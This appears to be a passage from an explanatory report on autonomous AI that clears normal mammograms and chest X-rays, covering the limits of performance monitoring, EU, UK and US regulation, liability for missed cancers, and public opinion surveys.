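Two changes can also hide each other. European programmes are extending screening to new age groups, as Vara notes. If the newly invited women tend to get higher scores while a new machine lowers everyone's, the share of women the AI clears may stay level even as it clears more women with cancer. Checking scores separately by age and machine would help, but each group would have fewer cases, so a change would take longer to detect.

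A rare disease is the hardest problem, because these signals detect changes and there may be none. Suppose 1 woman in 5,000 has a type of tumour that looks like healthy tissue to the AI. The site screens about 50,000 women a year, so about 10 of them have it. If the AI has cleared such women since its first day, the baseline already includes them, and every signal stays within its limits.

Even if an update caused the fault, the share cleared would rise by only 0.02 percentage points. The site would find about 290 cancers that year instead of 300, well within normal year-to-year variation. It would probably learn of the other ten only when the women returned with symptoms, and only if someone then checked who had read their mammograms.

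## Who may permit it, and who answers for a missed case?

Even a well-monitored boundary will miss some patients, so somebody has to decide whether hospitals may use it anyway and who must compensate the people it harms. The European Union (EU) lets companies sell software that clears X-rays on its own. The United Kingdom bars hospitals from using it that way, and American rules leave only a narrow way to permit it. Who must pay is still largely unsettled.

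### What the European certificates allow

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a certificate lets a company sell a device for a stated purpose. ChestLink and Vara are both certified in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. The class depends on how badly a wrong result could harm a patient, not on whether a doctor checks it. Grand Challenge lists Vara's earlier software, which only helped radiologists read images, in Class IIb too. So a hospital has to check the stated purpose, not the class, to find out whether software may act alone.

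Vara's certificate covers organised screening only, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, so a hospital can't use the software to clear the mammogram of a woman who has found a lump. At least one radiologist must read every mammogram the software doesn't clear. The Córdoba trial was stricter, with two radiologists reading every referred examination. If a programme adopted Vara's software and also cut the remaining readers from two to one, Córdoba's results would not cover the cut in readers.

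A certificate doesn't oblige anyone to use the software or override national screening rules. Germany's programme follows a binding guideline that requires double reading, as Eisemann and colleagues explain. More than half of that programme runs on Vara's software, by the company's count, but its sites can't let the software clear women on its own until the guideline changes. Vara accepts that some countries' guidelines don't yet permit clearing and says it doesn't expect programmes to start immediately. It argues that guideline writers previously had no certified product to write rules for.

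They will not find much direct evidence either. Vara calls PRAIM an important part of the evidence behind its certificate, but radiologists read every examination in that study, and the results for clearing came from a calculation afterwards. The company also funded the study, and it updated the AI models three times while the study was running. Eisemann and colleagues themselves want guidelines to define a setting in which AI-supported reading could replace double reading, and researchers to evaluate it, including its legal implications. (The Next Web faults Vara for giving the study's size as 461,818 women instead of 463,094. Both figures are in the paper, and the smaller one leaves out women with missing results or cancelled examinations.)

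A year before the certificate, the European Society of Breast Imaging advised radiologists to treat every AI product on the market as an optional aid (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*). The society accepted that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, but said that a radiologist may always overrule the software, which is impossible if no radiologist sees the case.

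### Does monitoring a site count as human oversight?

The EU's AI Act treats software like Vara's and ChestLink's as high-risk. Its *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty for medical devices to 2 August 2028. Vara's chief executive has written as though it already applied, but the company's Business Wire press release correctly describes it as a future requirement.

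Vara says that its monitoring system, ATMON, provides this oversight. The company interprets oversight to mean that a human must stay "on the loop", watching how the system performs, but need not approve each result.

The wording of the law gives this some support. The EU AI Act requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so it can take different forms. The Act is much more specific about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The European Commission explains that at least two competent people must normally verify such a result before anyone acts on it. If lawmakers had wanted a person to confirm every medical result, they could have written a similar rule.

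But "commensurate" also implies that software with more autonomy needs stricter oversight. According to the Commission's summary, people must also be able to monitor, interpret and override the system. They can't override a mammogram result if they don't know that anything is wrong with it. The duty also concerns oversight by people, and ATMON is software.

Monitoring by site could probably satisfy Article 14 if named people received the signals, understood them, and had the power to stop the AI from clearing cases and to recall any case it had cleared. Automatic monitoring alone would probably not be enough. No regulator or court has had to test this interpretation, because the duty does not yet apply.

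The rules may also change before 2028. The 2026 amendments let the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where device law already protects people equally well. The Commission must specify where by 2 August 2027 and keep the overall level of protection the same. Separately, it has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). A hospital that signs a five-year contract now can't be sure which oversight rules will apply when the contract ends.

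### Why Britain requires a person

In the UK, the obstacle to letting AI read X-rays alone is the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations. X-rays carry a small risk, so the regulations require a good reason for each exposure and a recorded evaluation of the result. If nobody evaluates an X-ray, the patient has been exposed to radiation without benefit.

The regulations assign these tasks to people: a referrer requests the image, a practitioner decides whether the exposure is justified, and an operator carries out practical tasks, which can include evaluating the image. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations*, written for developers in England, says that only a trained human operator can be responsible for that evaluation, so AI may support the decision but can't replace the person. The evaluation also has to cover what the image means for the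 patient, which may depend on symptoms or history that the software never receives.

The law applies to images made with radiation, regardless of how much harm a missed case would do. It covers chest X-rays and mammograms but not ordinary photographs, so, oddly, the NHS can let DERM clear a skin lesion that might be a melanoma but can't let ChestLink clear the X-ray of a healthy 25-year-old.

In their April 2026 article, Nash and colleagues propose that regulators, doctors, companies and patients first agree on the safety thresholds that software must meet, and then amend the regulations to let it report normal films alone. They also want an agreed definition of "normal", and want companies to disclose the criteria they used for it when developing and testing their software. Reports would carry a label showing that AI wrote them, and patients could opt out.

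The opt-out comes from data protection law, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they significantly affect someone. Parliament rewrote this part of UK law in 2025 but kept tighter limits for decisions based on health data. In practice, the hospital would have to record each patient's choice before the AI scored the film, and keep enough radiologists to read the films of everyone who opted out.

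The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (January 2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", whereas Nash and colleagues think products such as ChestLink could report chest X-rays in the UK in the short term. The college has the stronger case for now, because the chest X-ray studies did not follow cleared patients to find out who later became ill.

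The college doesn't rule out autonomy permanently. It wants regulators to demand more evidence as software becomes more autonomous or its mistakes more harmful, and to review a product again after any significant change to its model. It also proposes one national monitoring system, partly so that companies don't assess their own products. Clinicians would report errors to it, and it would collect performance data directly from hospitals. For cleared cases, the hospital data matter much more than clinicians' reports, because no radiologist sees those cases.

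### What American rules leave open

The FDA's regulation on triage software covers devices that reorder a radiologist's reading queue without removing cases from it. A company therefore can't get approval in that category for AI that acts alone only on normal cases.

A company could ask the FDA to create a new category, through a route called De Novo. IDx did this for IDx-DR, which checks eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy in family doctors' surgeries. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, and no clinician has to interpret its result. The Next Web calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, but the FDA had accepted the principle twenty years earlier, when it let laboratories archive low-scoring cervical slides unread. In both cases the disease usually develops slowly and patients are supposed to come back for another test.

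The Mammography Quality Standards Act also requires that a qualified physician interpret each mammogram and that the report name that physician. FDA approval of a product like Vara's would not remove this requirement. States also license doctors and decide who may practise medicine, which is why Doctronic needed an agreement with Utah.

Radiologists' organisations have opposed autonomy. In a joint letter of June 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without more rigorous testing and surveillance. The Córdoba trial and the large British chest X-ray studies, which came later, meet part of the demand for testing but not the demand for surveillance.

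### Who should pay for a missed case?

Suppose the AI clears an X-ray that shows a tumour, and the patient learns of the tumour a year later. The instructions for most radiology software make the professional who uses it responsible for decisions made with it. Nash and colleagues doubt that this can work when no professional made a decision. Some people would hold the maker responsible, and others would hold the hospital that chose the software responsible. Some members of the Royal College of Radiologists think a clinician should always share responsibility, but the college finds it unclear what that would mean in practice.

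There is little case law to settle this. The college lists three other proposals: the maker and the hospital share liability, the maker and the government share it, or the maker alone pays when its software acts autonomously. The American Medical Association took the last view in its 2019 policy, which says developers of autonomous AI should accept liability and insure themselves. The college wants a national debate on liability, including whether a doctor could be negligent for *not* using AI.

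The choice of who is liable for a missed case affects patients before anything goes wrong, because it changes how cautious a threshold the hospital and the AI's maker each want. Suppose 1,000 films have borderline scores and one shows serious disease that the AI would miss. Having radiologists read all 1,000 costs £8,000, and missing the disease does £100,000 worth of harm, so the films are worth reading. But most missed patients never find out or never claim. If one in twenty wins £100,000, the expected payout is only £5,000. A liable hospital would therefore save money by letting the AI clear the films, while a liable maker would lose money, because it earns only £1 for each film its software clears.

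| Who pays for the miss | Gain from clearing the 1,000 films | Expected payout | What that party would prefer |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hospital | £8,000 | £5,000 | Clear them |
| Maker | £1,000 | £5,000 | Refer them |
| Supervising doctor | £0 | £5,000 | Refer them |

The hospital is the least cautious because it saves the most. It would change its mind if more than 8% of missed patients filed claims. Liability therefore works better when someone finds the missed cases and tells the patients. But a hospital that has to pay for every miss it finds has a reason not to look. A legally required audit or a national monitoring system would take that choice away from the hospital.

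The maker could be too cautious. If every missed patient made a claim against it, it would want to refer any group of films with more than one serious miss per 100,000 to a human reader, although human reading is worth the cost only above eight per 100,000. It might also raise its price to cover the claims, or refuse to sell to hospitals with sicker patients.

A supervising doctor who answers for missed cases gains nothing from clearing films and would prefer to refer everything or refuse the job. In England the NHS normally pays damages for its employed doctors, so they would worry more about their careers than about money. Holding the doctor responsible is unfair if the doctor can't see the cleared films or change the threshold. It could also give a hospital someone to blame without making the software any safer, even though it may look like the safest arrangement.

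Whoever pays for a missed case must control the threshold. If the maker pays but the hospital sets the threshold, the hospital saves £8,000 and risks nothing. If they split the £5,000 cost equally, the hospital still wants to clear the films and the maker still wants to refer them, so the outcome depends on who controls the setting. ATMON sets the threshold at each of Vara's sites, which is a good reason for Vara to bear much of the cost. The hospital should remain liable for its own mistakes, such as sending children's films to software meant for adults.

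New EU product liability rules make it easier to hold the maker liable. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly cover software, so a patient harmed by a defective program can claim without proving that the company was careless. But a missed case doesn't prove that the software was defective. If a company states that its software clears 1% of abnormal films, and it does, a court may find that the product worked as promised. The patient would then need another route to compensation, even though the hospital and the maker both knew that some patients would be missed.

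### What the public accepts

In a Royal College of Radiologists survey, 80% of people supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI, according to Nash and colleagues. The figures come from the College's *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), for which the polling company J.L. Partners questioned 1,021 adults in Great Britain in December 2024. Nash and colleagues instead cite a 2023 journal article, which predates the poll.

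| View closest to the respondent's own | Share |
|---|---:|
| A radiologist examines the scan, using AI as a tool | 39% |
| AI works independently, and a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| AI works independently, without a radiologist | 5% |
| Doctors examine scans without AI | 13% |
| Don't know | 7% |

The first three rows add up to 80%, which includes the 5%. The college's January paper describes all 80% as supporting AI if there is enough clinical oversight, but only 75% chose an answer that included a doctor.

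The 5% also doesn't measure support for letting AI clear the normal scans while a radiologist reads the rest. None of the options described that arrangement. The 5% answer described AI examining scans and detecting illness with no radiologist involved.

A later survey found more willingness to let AI decide alone. For King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), Focaldata asked 2,093 UK adults in March when they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional's review. Only 36% insisted that a professional must always review them. Another 27% would accept AI alone for minor or non-urgent conditions, 23% once it had proved as accurate as professionals, and 16% if it greatly reduced waiting times. (People could choose several of these.)

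The people a boundary would affect most were more reluctant. Among those aged 65 and over, who have more X-rays than the young, 47% insisted on a review, compared with 21% of those aged 18 to 24. So did 40% of women and 31% of men. Yet the youngest group was also the most opposed to doctors using AI for clinical decisions at all, so answers evidently depend heavily on the question.

Most people (58%) thought patients should know in advance and be able to opt out when AI reviews X-rays and flags concerns to a professional. The NHS doesn't have to offer an opt-out when AI only assists a clinician. A larger majority (76%) wanted official approval of AI tools for patient care, even if that slowed their adoption.

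King's College London also asked whom people would hold most responsible if a professional used AI to read a scan and a problem was missed. The largest group, 34%, chose the professional, while 24% chose the hospital or NHS trust, 10% the regulators and 6% the company that developed the AI. Another 20% thought no single party was responsible. Under a normal-only boundary, the most popular answer would not apply, because no professional would have used the AI to read that scan.
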